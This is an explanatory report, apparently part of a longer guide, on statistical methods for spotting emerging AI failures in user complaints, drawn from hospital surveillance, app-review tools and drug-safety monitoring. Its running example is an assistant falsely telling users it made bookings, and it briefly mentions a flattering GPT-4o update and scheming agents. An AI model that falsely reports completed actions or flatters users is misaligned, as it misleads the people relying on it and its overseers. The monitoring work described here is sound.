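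Suppose that 9 such notes arrive in those three hours. The scan statistic compares two explanations. Either notes are still arriving at the normal rate, or the rate has risen to whatever level fits the count best. If C is the observed count and B the baseline, and C is larger than B, the score is

C ln(C/B) + B − C.

If C is no larger than B, the score is zero. Here the score is 9 × ln 6 + 1.5 − 9, or about 8.6. The score is a natural logarithm, so the observed count is about 5,600 times as probable under the raised rate as under the normal one. In the phantom bookings example, a category that rose from 200 complaints to 210 would score 0.2, and one that rose to 230 would score 2.1. Thirty complaints where one was expected would score 73.

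A score of 8.6 would be rare if the software checked only one group, because when 1.5 notes are expected, 9 or more arrive by chance only about once in 36,000 times. But with 25 topics, 53 hospitals and, say, 18 age bands, which form 171 unbroken ranges, the software checks about two million combinations every hour. If they were independent and 1.5 notes were expected in each, nearly 60 would reach 9 by chance each hour. The true number is much lower, because the real groups overlap heavily and far fewer notes are expected in most of them, but it is hard to calculate.

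Randomisation avoids the calculation. The software makes artificial data with no real clusters, for instance by shuffling the notes among hours, hospitals and patients, which keeps the number of notes on each subject the same. It then runs the whole search on the shuffled data and records the highest score, repeating the shuffle and search until it has, say, 999 scores. If only four of them reach 8.6, a score that high would come up by chance in about 5 of every 1,000 searches. If 300 of them reach it, chance could easily explain the 9 notes. Because the software searches each shuffled data set as widely as the real one, the comparison allows for the size of the search.

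A limit of 5 in 1,000 doesn't account for repeated searches. A program that searches every hour will get a result that extreme by chance about once every eight days, so a health department would want a stricter limit or a fixed number of clusters to check each day.

Real clusters can score far higher than 8.6. On 9 June 2020, nine people with ringing in both ears came to one New York hospital within an hour, and the group scored 38. The formula implies an expected count of only about 0.05 such patients. On a November morning in 2014, nine people reached another emergency department within 17 minutes of each other, and nearly all their notes recorded that they had drunk tainted coffee. No health department has a syndrome category for tainted coffee, and a count of stomach complaints would probably not have revealed the cluster.

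### Two blinded trials in New York

Nobles and colleagues tested the method on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. They compared it with a method that counted single words but used the same scan and score, so any difference in the results came from the topics. They merged and shuffled the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method and gave them to city health department staff, who did not know which method had produced which cluster.

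The staff judged 320 of the 500 clusters from semantic scan to be meaningful, a precision of 64%, compared with 246 of the 500 from the word counts, or 49%. To collect 100 meaningful clusters, they would have needed to read 159 from semantic scan or 225 from the word counts.

To count as "meaningful", however, a cluster only had to contain patients with something real in common, such as a car crash. Of the 200 highest-scoring clusters from semantic scan, the staff rated 102 as meaningful but of no particular interest to them, including 28 about motor accidents and eight about drunkenness. They rated another 26, or about four a year over six years, as highly relevant to public health, such as those about bacterial meningitis or synthetic drugs. Of the top 200 clusters from the word counts, they rated 17 as highly relevant.

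The trial also gave semantic scan an advantage it would not have in real use. Its historical topics came from a sample of all six years, so the search of the 2011 notes used topics drawn partly from 2015 notes. Nobody has a complete list of the unusual events in those years, so the trial cannot show how many the method missed.

The second trial was closer to daily work. It covered 38 weeks of 2016 and used historical topics only from the year before. Each day, staff reviewed the five highest-scoring clusters from each of two versions of the software and marked each cluster as one to monitor, one to ignore, or meaningless. One version stayed the same throughout, while the other added the marked topics to its frozen ones every two weeks. It kept scanning the topics staff wanted to monitor but stopped scanning those they wanted to ignore, so notes about another car crash would go to a topic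 that no longer produced alerts.

The version that learned found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for the unchanged version. Clusters similar to ones that staff had chosen to ignore fell from 78 to 3.

The extra 17 came from topics that staff had asked the software to monitor, such as smoke inhalation and carbon monoxide, which accounted for 18 of the 49. The other 31 came from emerging topics, about the same number as the 32 found by the unchanged version. But those 31 covered 24 kinds of event, while the 32 covered only 18. Feedback therefore left the number of discoveries from emerging topics about the same but made them more varied, presumably because fewer repeats took up places in the daily five.

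The second trial also gives a better idea of the workload. Five clusters a day for 38 weeks is about 1,330 clusters, and even with feedback only one in 27 was highly relevant. That rate would be tolerable if, as Nobles and colleagues expect, a daily check takes a few minutes unless a cluster needs following up.

Ignoring a topic has a risk that the trial did not measure. If complaints about a new problem use much the same words as complaints about an ignored one, the software will probably assign them to the ignored topic and never show them to anyone. For example, if reviewers at an AI company tell the software to ignore complaints about clinics that cancel appointments, it could also hide complaints about the phantom bookings.

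### Where semantic scan is weak

Covid-19 was a hard test because its usual symptoms, cough and fever, are so common. Nobles and colleagues ran the method on New York's notes from March to June 2020. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to Covid, and 32 of the 33 came from emerging topics, so even common words formed new topics once enough patients used them. But the earliest of the 33 was on 17 March, 16 days after the city confirmed its first case. The results show that the method could recognise a large outbreak but not that it would have given early warning, although it may have produced weaker signs before 17 March.

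Its topics also depend on the exact words used. If one hospital writes "short of breath" and another "dyspnea", the software may put the same illness into two topics and score each one lower. The researchers measured how similar two topics were by taking the smaller of each word's two probabilities and adding these up. If one topic consists of "motor" (0.4), "vehicle" (0.4) and "crash" (0.2), and another of "motor" (0.33), "vehicle" (0.33) and "accident" (0.34), their similarity is 0.66. "Crash" and "accident" add nothing to it, although they mean the same thing here.

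The results also vary somewhat between runs, because the topic model starts at random. When the researchers repeated the analysis for March and April 2020 on nine-tenths of the data, 22 of the top 30 clusters were the same. They advise health departments to use the method alongside their syndromes and not to treat a lack of findings as proof that nothing is happening. The code is free, and any department that already collects such notes can get it from the Machine Learning for Good Laboratory's *Pre-Syndromic Surveillance* page.

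### Scanning a tree of diagnoses

New York's health department has since tried using hospitals' diagnosis codes instead of the nurses' notes. The codes form a tree, in which a broad branch such as infectious diseases divides into narrower ones that end in single diagnoses such as hand, foot and mouth disease. *Asyndromic Surveillance of New York City Emergency Department Diagnoses* describes a tree-temporal scan, which looks for an unusual increase at every level of this tree and over any recent period. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide beforehand how broadly to group diagnoses.

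The department ran the scan every day from April to August 2025. During extreme heat in June, the scan flagged hospital admissions for acute kidney failure, and the department contacted dialysis networks. The department also contacted child care programmes after a long-lasting signal for hand, foot and mouth disease. Other signals were less surprising, such as burns from fireworks and a seasonal rise in swimmer's ear. On data from 2020, the scan would have flagged admissions for viral pneumonia on 13 March, two days before officials announced that Covid was spreading widely in the city.

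A tree of codes avoids the problem of misspellings and synonyms, but the scan can only find increases concentrated within a branch. An operator could scan a taxonomy of AI harms in the same way, with its domains as broad branches and subdomains as narrow ones. That would help detect a new failure if reviewers consistently put its reports in one place, but would help little if they scattered the reports over several branches, as can happen with delusions fed by chatbots.

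### Complaints about apps

Software companies have a similar problem with reviews and feedback, but they have the advantage over hospitals of knowing when they changed the product. *iFeedback* (2019), which describes a tool for detecting problems from users' feedback, explains that companies read feedback because automatic monitoring of their own servers can't detect many faults in the user interface or in partners' systems.

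*Online App Review Analysis for Identifying Emerging Issues* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) introduces IDEA, a tool that fits ten topics to the reviews of each version of an app. It starts from the topics of the previous three versions, so topic 4 in one version is comparable with topic 4 in the next. When the words in a topic change unusually much between two versions, IDEA flags the topic and labels it with typical phrases and sentences, preferring those from long reviews with low ratings.

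The researchers tested IDEA on 164,026 reviews of six popular apps, including YouTube and eBay. They counted a flagged issue as correct if the developers mentioned it in the release notes for the next version. On average, 60% of the issues IDEA flagged were correct, compared with 41% for an older topic model. IDEA also covered 60% of the changes in the release notes, but that figure includes issues it listed without flagging as new.

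Release notes are a poor standard for unforeseen failures, because they contain only what the developers noticed and chose to mention. For example, IDEA flagged battery drain in one version of YouTube. The problem wasn't in the next release notes, so the flag counted as an error, even though posts about the battery rose sharply on YouTube's forum. *Emerging App Issue Identification via Online Joint Sentiment-Topic Tracing* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) later traced users' sentiment together with the topics.

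The company behind WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users, tried IDEA and found it slow and unstable. *Emerging app issue identification from user feedback* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the replacement, DIVER, which uses no topic model. DIVER collects sets of words that often occur in the same review, such as "hear" and "sound", and calculates what share of reviews contains each set. On the third day after a release, for example, it compares that share with the share on the third day after previous releases, and also with the share on earlier days of the same version. It flags a set only if its share is more than 1.2 standard deviations above average in both comparisons. The comparison with previous releases prevents false alarms from words like "update" and "download", which become more common after every release.

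In July 2017, WeChat released a version in which sound did not work properly. Complaints about sound rose from about 1,000 a day to more than 2,000 before the company found the fault two days later. On 1 July, four days before the release, only ten people testing the version had complained about sound, but their complaints made up more than 30% of all feedback on the test version. According to Gao and colleagues, DIVER would have flagged the problem. Keeping the feedback on each version separate helped greatly, because ten complaints would have gone unnoticed among the 60,000 reviews that WeChat received each day.

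DIVER found all 18 new issues that WeChat's senior developers had confirmed in 181,679 reviews from early 2018, with a precision of 67%. IDEA found 68% of them, with a precision of 37%. The comparison favours DIVER because the developers had used it to help draw up the list of 18, so an issue that both they and DIVER missed could not count against it. Half of DIVER's false alarms came from reviews with no useful information, such as complaints from 18 people that strangers nearby had not answered their greetings.

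In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) show how much of such feedback is irrelevant. They collected a year of feedback on six WeChat services, more than 50 million items, and trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify items that reported a fault. The classifier was right about 90% of the time. The share of items that reported a fault ranged from 11% for the workplace service to 67% for the main app. The rest included questions, feature requests, such as one for a yawning emoji, and complaints about users' bosses.

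They also looked at 509 faults that the company had investigated after feedback from users. Serious faults usually attracted more feedback, but one fault in the second most serious of five classes had only 15 reports, while one in the least serious class had 10,500. An operator who investigated the largest clusters first would have reached the fault with 15 reports very late. The length and tone of a complaint gave little help in judging how serious it was, except that tone helped in games. Engineers said they often had to know the service well, and sometimes read its code or logs, to judge seriousness.

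### What would change for complaints about AI

The scan needs only dated complaints, a way to group them and some fields to search over. Other fields would have to replace hospital, hour, age and sex.

| Field in the hospital data | Possible replacement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of arrival | Day of the complaint, or days since the model's release | Relatives may complain months after the harm |
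| Hospital | Product, or the company that deployed the model | Outsiders may not know which model a product uses |
| Range of ages | Range of successive model versions | A model can change while its public name stays the same, as GPT-4o did |
| Sex | Language | The software has to recognise the same complaint in several languages |
| None | User group, such as new users, children or customers of one business | The operator may not know who belongs to it, or may not be allowed to use the information |

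These fields matter because a failure often affects one group much more than others. Suppose an operator normally gets 40 complaints a week about missed appointments, including two from Portuguese speakers who use the newest version. After an update, this group sends nine extra complaints and everyone else sends the usual number. The total rises from 40 to 49, which scores only 0.9, but the group's count rises from 2 to 11, which scores 9.8.

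Extra fields also enlarge the search. With 25 topics, seven possible periods, four products, six versions and twenty languages, there are nearly 390,000 combinations. Running the same search on shuffled data would show how high a score must be to be unlikely to arise by chance. The operator is in the best position to run such a search because it can attach the version and language to each complaint automatically. Collections built by outsiders often lack these details.

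A large language model, which none of these tools uses, could also improve the grouping. It could summarise what went wrong in each complaint, and software could then group the summaries by meaning, as Clio does with conversations. "It never made the reservation" and "no record of my booking" would probably end up together, although they share no important words. However, the model might describe an unfamiliar failure in familiar terms. A partial remedy, based on the frozen topics in semantic scan, would be to set aside complaints that resemble old ones and group only the rest.

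None of the searches of AI complaints or conversations described so far included a trial like New York's. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a test in which reviewers rated clusters from two methods without knowing which method produced each cluster. Companies may have run such tests privately.

An operator could run an inexpensive trial on a year of old complaints by applying semantic scan and a simple word count to each day and giving reviewers the top five clusters from each method in random order. If the year included a failure that later became public, such as the flattering update to GPT-4o, the trial could also measure how many days passed between the first complaint about it and the first highly ranked cluster. The New York trials did not measure this delay for any event. The operator should also include ordinary months, because reviewers who know the data contain a famous failure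 will look for it.

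## When do reports exceed what chance and publicity would produce?

Once software has grouped complaints about the same problem, someone has to judge whether the group is larger than expected. The scan statistic compares it with earlier weeks, but that works badly for a product that is new or whose number of users is changing fast. Drug regulators have dealt with this difficulty for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took each drug, so regulators compare the reports with one another.

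### Comparing one product with the rest

Disproportionality means that a complaint is more common among reports about one product than among reports about others. Suppose 12 of an operator's 400 reports about a new version of its model mention the phantom bookings from the earlier example, compared with 30 of 6,000 reports about other versions.

| | Phantom bookings | Everything else | All reports |
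|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Other versions | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share in the first row by the share in the second. Here it is 3% (12/400) divided by 0.5% (30/6,000), which is 6.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set minimum criteria that are still customary: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table's four inner numbers are from those expected if the version made no difference. A value of 4 or more comes up by chance about one time in twenty. The booking complaints have a value of about 32, so they pass easily.

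When Evans and colleagues applied these criteria to British reports about 15 new drugs, 481 combinations of a drug and a reaction passed. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. An operator should likewise expect many alarms about faults its engineers already know about.

Another common rule uses the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. In the example, it runs from about 3.1 to 11.6. The rule requires a lower end above 1 and at least three reports. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the rule works better without a separate minimum for the ratio. An analyst who gets too many false alarms should require more reports rather than a higher ratio,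 because a real side effect may increase a risk only modestly.

The agency also warns that performance depends on the database, so each organisation should test its rules on its own reports. This testing matters even more for AI, because the evidence for these thresholds comes from medicines.

The method needs complaints already sorted into types, and the choice of types affects the result. For drugs, the agency treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single case without a specialist's help could not be expected to choose between them. By the same test, an analyst looking for phantom bookings should count "inaccurate answer" and "feature not working" together.

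### Shrinking small counts

Ratios of observed to expected reports are erratic when there are few reports. If an analyst expects 0.05 reports of some failure and one arrives, the ratio is 20, although a single report is very weak evidence. Bayesian measures deal with this by starting from the assumption that the product and the complaint are unrelated and moving away from it only as reports accumulate.

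The World Health Organization's drug-safety centre in Uppsala uses the information component, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports. A simple version adds half a report to both numbers before dividing. For a single report where 0.05 were expected, this lowers the ratio from 20 to 1.5/0.55, or about 2.7.

Larger counts change much less. The new version accounts for 400 of the 6,400 reports, so one would expect about 2.6 of the 42 booking complaints to involve it. It has 12, or 4.6 times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR of 6 because the comparison now includes the new version's own reports. Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts reduces the ratio to 4.0, which gives an information component of 2. The usual threshold is that the lower end of the information component's 95% interval is above zero.

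The US Food and Drug Administration uses a related measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean, in which the amount of shrinkage is estimated from the whole database. Its customary threshold is stricter, requiring the lower end of a 90% interval to be at least 2.

### Why a ratio of 6 is not a sixfold risk

Suppose the new version has handled 4 million conversations and the others 10 million. Both then have three booking complaints per million conversations. The rest of the product has improved, so users of the new version complain much less about everything else. That alone keeps the PRR at 6 and makes an unchanged booking fault look new.

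Drug regulators often can't calculate how many reports to expect from actual use, but an operator can, because it knows how many conversations each version has handled. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes the same calculation for medicines. Where insurance records show who took a drug and for how long, researchers can base the expected number on that use instead of on other reports.

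The users of two versions may also differ. Imagine that the operator released the new version only on phones, where bookings have always failed more often:

| | New version | Other versions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone users | 12 of 400 (3%) | 18 of 600 (3%) | 1 |
| Desktop users | none | 12 of 5,400 (0.2%) | – |
| Everyone | 12 of 400 (3%) | 30 of 6,000 (0.5%) | 6 |

The totals are the same as before, but the ratio among phone users is 1, so the new version is no worse. Calculating the ratio separately for each subgroup shows this. The European Medicines Agency says subgroup calculations also improve detection in large international databases, and that age and region are the most promising ways to divide the reports. Subgroup calculations may not help in small databases, because each subgroup has too few reports.

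Researchers often forget these limits. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the method, cites an examination of 100 published drug studies, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or used the ratios to compare the safety of drugs. It also warns against reading a low ratio as proof of safety.

### A test that runs as reports arrive

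An operator would like to check after every new report, but each repeat of an ordinary test adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the hourly scans of hospital notes.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that an operator can check continuously. It asks whether some group of people is over-represented among the reports about one system. Let p be the group's share of everyone who used the system, and q its share of the people who report harm. The analyst chooses a factor β, such as 2. For each group the test compares two hypotheses:

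- the null hypothesis, that q is less than βp;
- the alternative, that q is greater than βp.

In the version the researchers favour, the test works like a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each report, stakes some of it on the report's coming from the group. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler should not expect to get rich. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false. The test records the logarithm of the fortune, ω, and updates it after each report:

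new ω = old ω + ln(1 + λ(x − βp)).

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The stake λ lies between 0 and 1. The software sets it using only earlier reports, raising it when reports keep coming from the group.

Suppose Portuguese speakers are 5% of users and β is 2, so βp is 0.1. With the stake fixed at its maximum of 1, each report from a Portuguese speaker multiplies the fortune by 1.9 and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 10% of reports come from this group, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9, which is 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If 25% do, the fortune grows by about 8% per report.

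If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of the fortune *ever* reaching 10 is at most 10%, by Ville's inequality. An operator watching one group could therefore raise an alarm at 10 and keep its lifetime risk of a false alarm to at most 10%, however often it checked.

With many groups, some gambler will eventually be lucky. The researchers use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of groups. For 20 groups the fortune has to reach 200 instead of 10. This sounds harsh, but the fortune grows exponentially. In the example, it would take about 28 reports to reach 10 and about 65 to reach 200. Watching 2,000 groups would raise the threshold to 20,000 but the wait only to about 122 reports. (The real test would take somewhat longer, because it has to learn how much to stake.)

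If two groups are equally over-represented, the test will normally flag the larger one first. Small groups therefore wait longer for an alarm, even when the system harms their members just as often.

### From over-representation to risk

A group may be over-represented in reports because the system harms it more often or because its members are readier to complain. The test can't separate these explanations, but Dai and colleagues show that an assumed limit on over-reporting gives a lower bound on the group's risk. If the group files at most b times as many reports per case of real harm as the whole population, and is over-represented by a factor of at least β, then its risk is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25 (at most 25% over-reporting), the risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

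The paper also derives an absolute rate of harm, but the result depends heavily on guesses about reporting rates. Suppose a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.5, and its unharmed members report at the population's average rate. If its harmed members report at twice that rate, at least half of the group has suffered harm. If they report at ten times that rate, which is just as believable, the minimum falls to about 6%.

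### Young men and myocarditis

Covid-19 vaccines carry a small risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Dai and colleagues replayed the American reports of myocarditis after vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% risk of any false alarm.

With β at 2, all three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The fastest version, which is only approximately valid for small numbers, needed 34 reports and would have raised the alarm on 22 February 2021. The betting test needed 61 reports and would have raised it on 23 March. A more cautious test that simply counts reports needed 69, which would have taken until 28 March. These totals include myocarditis reports from everybody, not just young men. The order in which reports arrive matters somewhat. When the researchers shuffled the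 reports 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

This is quick, and the answer was right. But the researchers knew to select reports that mentioned myocarditis. They suggest that published case studies could have prompted that choice in early 2021, in which case doctors would have found the problem and the test would have found who was most at risk. The researchers also partly estimated each group's share of vaccinated people by multiplying the shares for age and sex, because the government did not publish figures for the two combined. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so their over-representation alone could not show that the vaccine was the cause.

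### Refused mortgages

The second, harder trial used American mortgage decisions from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 refused applicants at three large lenders and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. They looked for which of 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, suffered this harm more often than average.

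The researchers had no complaints to analyse, so they simulated them. In one version, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In another, everyone who had been refused complained, and in a third, those with the worst finances were the most likely to. The third version is the most misleading, because most of its complaints come from people who have not suffered the harm in question.

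| Reporting pattern | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | True risk of flagged group | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | True risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy finances report most | 638 | 1.70 times average | 16,425 | 1.98 times average |
| Everyone reports | 519 | 1.65 times average | 9,977 | 1.89 times average |
| Poor finances report most | 403 | 1.65 times average | 4,629 | 1.76 times average |

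These figures are averages for the betting test over 100 random orders. The flagged groups really were at higher risk under all three patterns, but raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test 11 to 26 times slower. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which can be done in their method without a new correction.

The simulation also gives an idea of how large b can be. When everyone reported, one group sent 2.3 times as many reports per real harm as the average, and under the least favourable pattern the figure was 2.7. The 25% limit in the earlier example would have been far too optimistic. With β at 1.8 and b at 2.3, the formula guarantees only that a group's risk is at least 0.78 times the average, which doesn't show that the risk is elevated. The flagged groups' true risk was well above this minimum, but an operator working from real complaints would have no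 way of knowing that.

Neither trial used complaints about an AI chatbot or agent, but the test could run on them if the operator knew what share of its users belonged to each group. The groups need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues mention batches of a medicine, and model versions or business customers would also work. But somebody has to name the harm before the test can start, so for an unforeseen failure, the test can show who is most affected only after a reader or a program has found the cluster of complaints.

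### What distorts the numbers

Statistical tests account for chance but not for changes in people's willingness to report, and a large enough change will produce a significant result on any of them. The next table applies several such changes, and some harmless ones, to the booking example.

| What happens | New version | Other versions | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 400 | 30 of 6,000 | 6.0 |
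| Use of the new version doubles | 24 of 800 | 30 of 6,000 | 6.0 |
| All users become half as likely to report | 6 of 200 | 15 of 3,000 | 6.0 |
| A price rise brings 400 unrelated complaints | 12 of 800 | 30 of 6,000 | 3.0 |
| A news story doubles reports of this failure in the new version | 24 of 412 | 30 of 6,000 | 11.7 |
| Six of the 12 reports prove to be duplicates | 6 of 394 | 30 of 6,000 | 3.0 |
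| An older version becomes notorious for the same failure | 12 of 400 | 300 of 6,270 | 0.6 |

The last row shows what drug researchers call masking. The new version still has its 12 complaints, but the comparison group now has so many that they no longer stand out. An analyst can uncover them by recalculating the ratio without the notorious version.

Reporting systems miss about 95% of side effects, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. If the same were true of an AI failure that affected 40 people, the operator would get about two reports, fewer than the usual minimum of three. Uniform under-reporting does less damage than uneven under-reporting because it doesn't change the ratio.

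Rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, increased the risk of heart attacks, but the World Health Organization's database at first contained extremely few reports of them. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* suggests that this was because many of the patients already had a high risk of heart disease, so doctors had no particular reason to suspect the drug. The study found that insurance claims and medical records could have revealed the problem in 2000 or 2001, about four years before the reports did. More sensitive statistics would not have helped much, because there were so few reports to analyze.

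An operator can correct for this by looking at outcomes or conversations directly. It could also ask a random sample of users whether they encountered the problem and whether they reported it, which would give a rough estimate of how many reports are missing from each group.

**News coverage.** *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* measured how publicity affected reports in New Zealand about the antidepressant venlafaxine, in connection with a switch to a generic version. The national monitoring centre received six reports a month before any coverage, about 25 after newspaper stories, and about 79 during four months of television coverage. Nocebo symptoms are symptoms that people develop because they expect them, so some of the extra reports may have described real discomfort that the coverage had helped to cause. Similarly, when an AI failure becomes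 famous, people try to provoke it, and their screenshots show real failures that the publicity helped to cause.

The most useful check is to recalculate using only reports sent before the first news story. If the ratio was already high, publicity can't explain it. The complaints about phantom braking pass this check, because their monthly rate had risen more than twentyfold before the Washington Post wrote about them. Reports sent later are less useful, even when they describe earlier events, because the story may have prompted people to send them.

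If there are too few early reports, a comparison with other complaints can help. General publicity about a product tends to increase all complaints about it, and the European Medicines Agency notes that this affects changes in a ratio less than changes in a count. A ratio doesn't help when the publicity is about one particular failure, as the table shows. In that case, researchers can compare the growth in reports with the growth in discussion, as the search of X for scheming agents did, but this is only a rough correction.

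Some reports are duplicates, because one person may complain in the app, on Reddit and to a regulator, and other people may repost the screenshot. No method of finding duplicates is fully reliable, so drug researchers advise reading the reports behind a signal as well as running software. Matching by wording is particularly risky with AI. If a model makes the same mistake for thirty people, their complaints will look alike, and software that merges similar texts could reduce them to one report. Matching by account, conversation and time is safer where the operator has that data.

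**Organised campaigns.** The European Medicines Agency lists several reasons drug reports can increase without a new hazard, including patient support schemes that encourage reporting. A user forum or a law firm looking for clients could similarly increase complaints about AI. Signs of a campaign include identical phrases, many new accounts and a sudden start on one day. An analyst can calculate the ratio with and without those reports. If the remaining reports are still disproportionate, the signal does not depend on the campaign. Otherwise, the campaign's reports are still worth examining, because people harmed by a system have good reason to organise.

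Growth in use increases the number of reports. Dividing by the number of conversations, or comparing proportions, removes most of this effect. But new users make beginners' mistakes and complain about different things than existing users do, so the fairest comparison for a version's first month is the first month of earlier versions.

Ratios calculated over a product's whole history have the opposite weakness, which is that they react too slowly. Suppose a version has 10,000 old reports and 50 of them, or 0.5%, mention a failure, which is also the normal rate for other versions. This week 200 more reports arrive and ten of them mention it. The ratio for the week is 10, but the ratio for all 10,200 reports is only 1.2. An operator that updates its model often should calculate both ratios.

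A rule with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on each combination of complaint and version will flag about 250 of 10,000 combinations even if nothing is wrong. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a review of 92 drug studies, which found that few had adequately dealt with the false alarms that come from searching many patterns.

Shuffling the data, as in the scan statistic, is one solution. The Bonferroni correction is another, but for 10,000 combinations it requires each result to have a probability below 0.000005 under chance alone, which would hide many real failures. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a Japanese study of antibiotics, uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged combinations,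 whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. The procedure becomes less strict as more combinations stand out. If 100 of the 10,000 pass, the probability threshold for the weakest of them is 0.0005.

Some researchers instead require several measures to agree. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* counts a signal only if it passes the thresholds of four measures. This screens out flukes from small counts but adds little protection against publicity, because all four measures use the same reports. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* cites work showing that reporting bias affects the Bayesian measures too.

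### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good test will raise mostly false alarms if real failures are rare among the clusters it checks. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 candidate clusters, 20 of which reflect real failures. The test detects 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other clusters. It will flag 18 of the 20 real failures and 49 of the 980 other clusters, so 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, will be correct.

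The answer depends strongly on how common real failures are:

| Candidates that are real | Correct alarms, if the test flags 5% of the others | Correct alarms, if it flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% |
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 65% |
| 1 in 500 | 3% | 15% |

Nobody has published the first-column figure for AI complaints, and it will vary with how an operator chooses its candidates. A search that tries every combination of complaint, version and language will produce far more worthless candidates than a person who reads complaints and picks out the odd ones.

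Checking the alarms against a second source can remove most of the false ones. If the second check is as accurate as the first, about 16 of the 18 real failures and two or three of the 49 false alarms will pass it, so about 87% of the remaining alarms will be correct. This holds only if the errors in the two checks are independent. App reviews and Reddit posts from the week of a big news story would not be independent, since the same story could have produced both.

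A stricter test usually misses more real failures. If reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% also reduced detection from 90% to 70%, the operator would investigate about ten false alarms instead of 49 but miss six real failures instead of two. The stricter test would be better for table formatting faults, but most operators should prefer the looser one for advice that might lead someone to stop taking medication. Drug regulators make a similar distinction by keeping a list of medically important events and reviewing those first.

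## How is a suspected cluster checked and traced to a cause?

A cluster may be too large for chance or publicity to explain and still give no hint of its cause. Health departments have a routine for tracing outbreaks of disease, and most of it works for software too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches it in 13 steps in *Lesson 6* of a course on epidemiology. Condensed to seven, the steps have fairly close counterparts in AI:

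| Step | In an outbreak | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Define a case | Symptoms, place and period | What the system did, in which product, since when |
| List the cases | One row per patient, with age, date of onset and test results | One row per report, with date of the conversation, version, platform and language |
| Look for more | Ask doctors, hospitals and patients | Search stored conversations and other complaint channels |
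| Confirm the problem | Examine patients, run laboratory tests | Run the same prompts again |
| Compare | Ill people with well people | Affected users or versions with unaffected ones |
| Remove the suspected cause | Throw away the food | Restore the old version |
| Keep counting | See whether new cases stop | See whether new failures stop |

Investigators often do several steps at once. If they already know how to stop the harm, the CDC wants them to do that before investigating. One child with measles can justify a vaccination campaign before anyone knows how the child caught it.

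### Deciding what counts as a case

A case definition is a written set of criteria for deciding which reports count as cases. For the phantom bookings from earlier sections, a report could count if, on or after 1 March, the assistant told a user it had made a booking when it had not. Analysts can also grade the cases, for example as confirmed if the transcript contains the claim and the business has no record of the booking, probable if they have only the transcript, and possible if they have only the user's word.

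The case definition must not include the suspected cause, though CDC says including it is a common mistake. If analysts count only phantom bookings made by the new version, every case will involve the new version, and they can't tell whether the old version makes phantom bookings too.

With a familiar disease, investigators often start with a loose definition of a case so they don't miss anyone. They tighten it before testing explanations, because patients with other illnesses would blur the comparison. With a new disease, they often start with a narrow definition. The first definitions of AIDS and SARS were narrow so that nearly everyone who met them had the disease, and health officials could broaden them once a test existed. A narrow start is probably also better for unforeseen AI failures, since a vague definition such as "the answers got worse" can easily combine several faults.

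The first cases noticed are often few and unrepresentative, so the next step is to look for more. For example, an operator can search its stored conversations for ones where the system falsely claimed to have made a booking, and find affected users who never noticed or never complained.

Outbreak investigators then plot cases by the date people fell ill, not the date of the report. A sudden rise suggests that many people were exposed to the same source at about the same time. The operator of an AI system can similarly plot failures by the date of the conversation and compare them with its record of software changes. That record should include changes nobody expected to affect the system's answers.

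### Comparing the ill with the well

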